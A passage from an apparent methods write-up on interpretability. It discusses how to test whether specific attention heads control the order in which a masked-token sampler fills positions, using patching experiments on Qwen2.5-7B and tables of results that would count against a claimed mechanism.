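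The measure of order has to match the sampler. Suppose one mask has two candidate tokens, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and another has one candidate at 0.60 and 40 others at 0.01 each. A sampler that ranks by top probability fills the second mask first. A sampler that ranks by entropy fills the first mask first, because its entropy is 0.69 nats and the second's is 2.15. A patch could therefore reverse the order under one sampler but not the other. For an entropy-based sampler, $D$ should be the entropy at $j$ minus the entropy at $i$.

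**Roles that do not transfer.** A head may be necessary for an order in one text without carrying a general instruction such as "fill this position early". Quirke tested this distinction on attention heads in three autoregressive models, including Qwen2.5-7B. In prompts about adding and subtracting times, removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats. The leading head also passed the next test, in which restoring its normal output at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage it caused.

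Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose more, by 1.338, when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The copied output therefore carried something general about the context rather than the instruction to add.

In another test, a patch in Qwen raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222 without changing which answer ranked first, even in close cases. The same problem arises when $D$ shifts but the order never reverses.

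A claim about order needs similar controls. Suppose a head seems to make the sampler start beside visible text. Copying its output from a cooking text into an arithmetic text with a different layout should shift the order towards the one the cooking text's layout would produce. Copying from a text with the same layout as the arithmetic text should have little effect, whatever its topic. If both patches shift $D$ equally, the head's role does not transfer.

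### What would count against a mechanism

For example, the claim that neighbour heads cause a sampler to fill masks next to visible text first could fail each test in a different way.

| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Patch the neighbour heads together in matched inputs | $D$ moves no more than after patching the same number of random heads from the same layers |
| Use pairs in which a small recovery would reverse the order | $D$ moves, but the preferred mask almost never changes |
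| Run the network on fixed intermediate texts | the choices change only at steps where neither mask has a visible neighbour |
| Remove the heads during free generation | the sampler fills masks beside visible text as often as before |
| Copy the heads' output between unrelated texts | the effect follows the topic of the source, not its layout |

If the heads change the choices in fixed texts but not the order in free runs, the claim about generation would be wrong, but the claim about single predictions could still be right. In that case, the heads influence confidence, but other components or the existing text are strong enough to determine the order without them.

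A negative result also means little unless the method could have found an effect. One check is to copy the residual stream at every position from the clean run after the same layer. If both inputs have the same length, the remaining layers then compute exactly what they did in the clean run, so recovery below 100% indicates a software error.

This check doesn't show that patching a single head would be sensitive enough. Quirke tried to establish sensitivity with a vector already known to represent a task. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but changed nothing when the prompt clearly asked for something else. A comparable check for order would need a head whose effect on the ranking is already known, perhaps in a small model trained to fill positions in a prescribed order.
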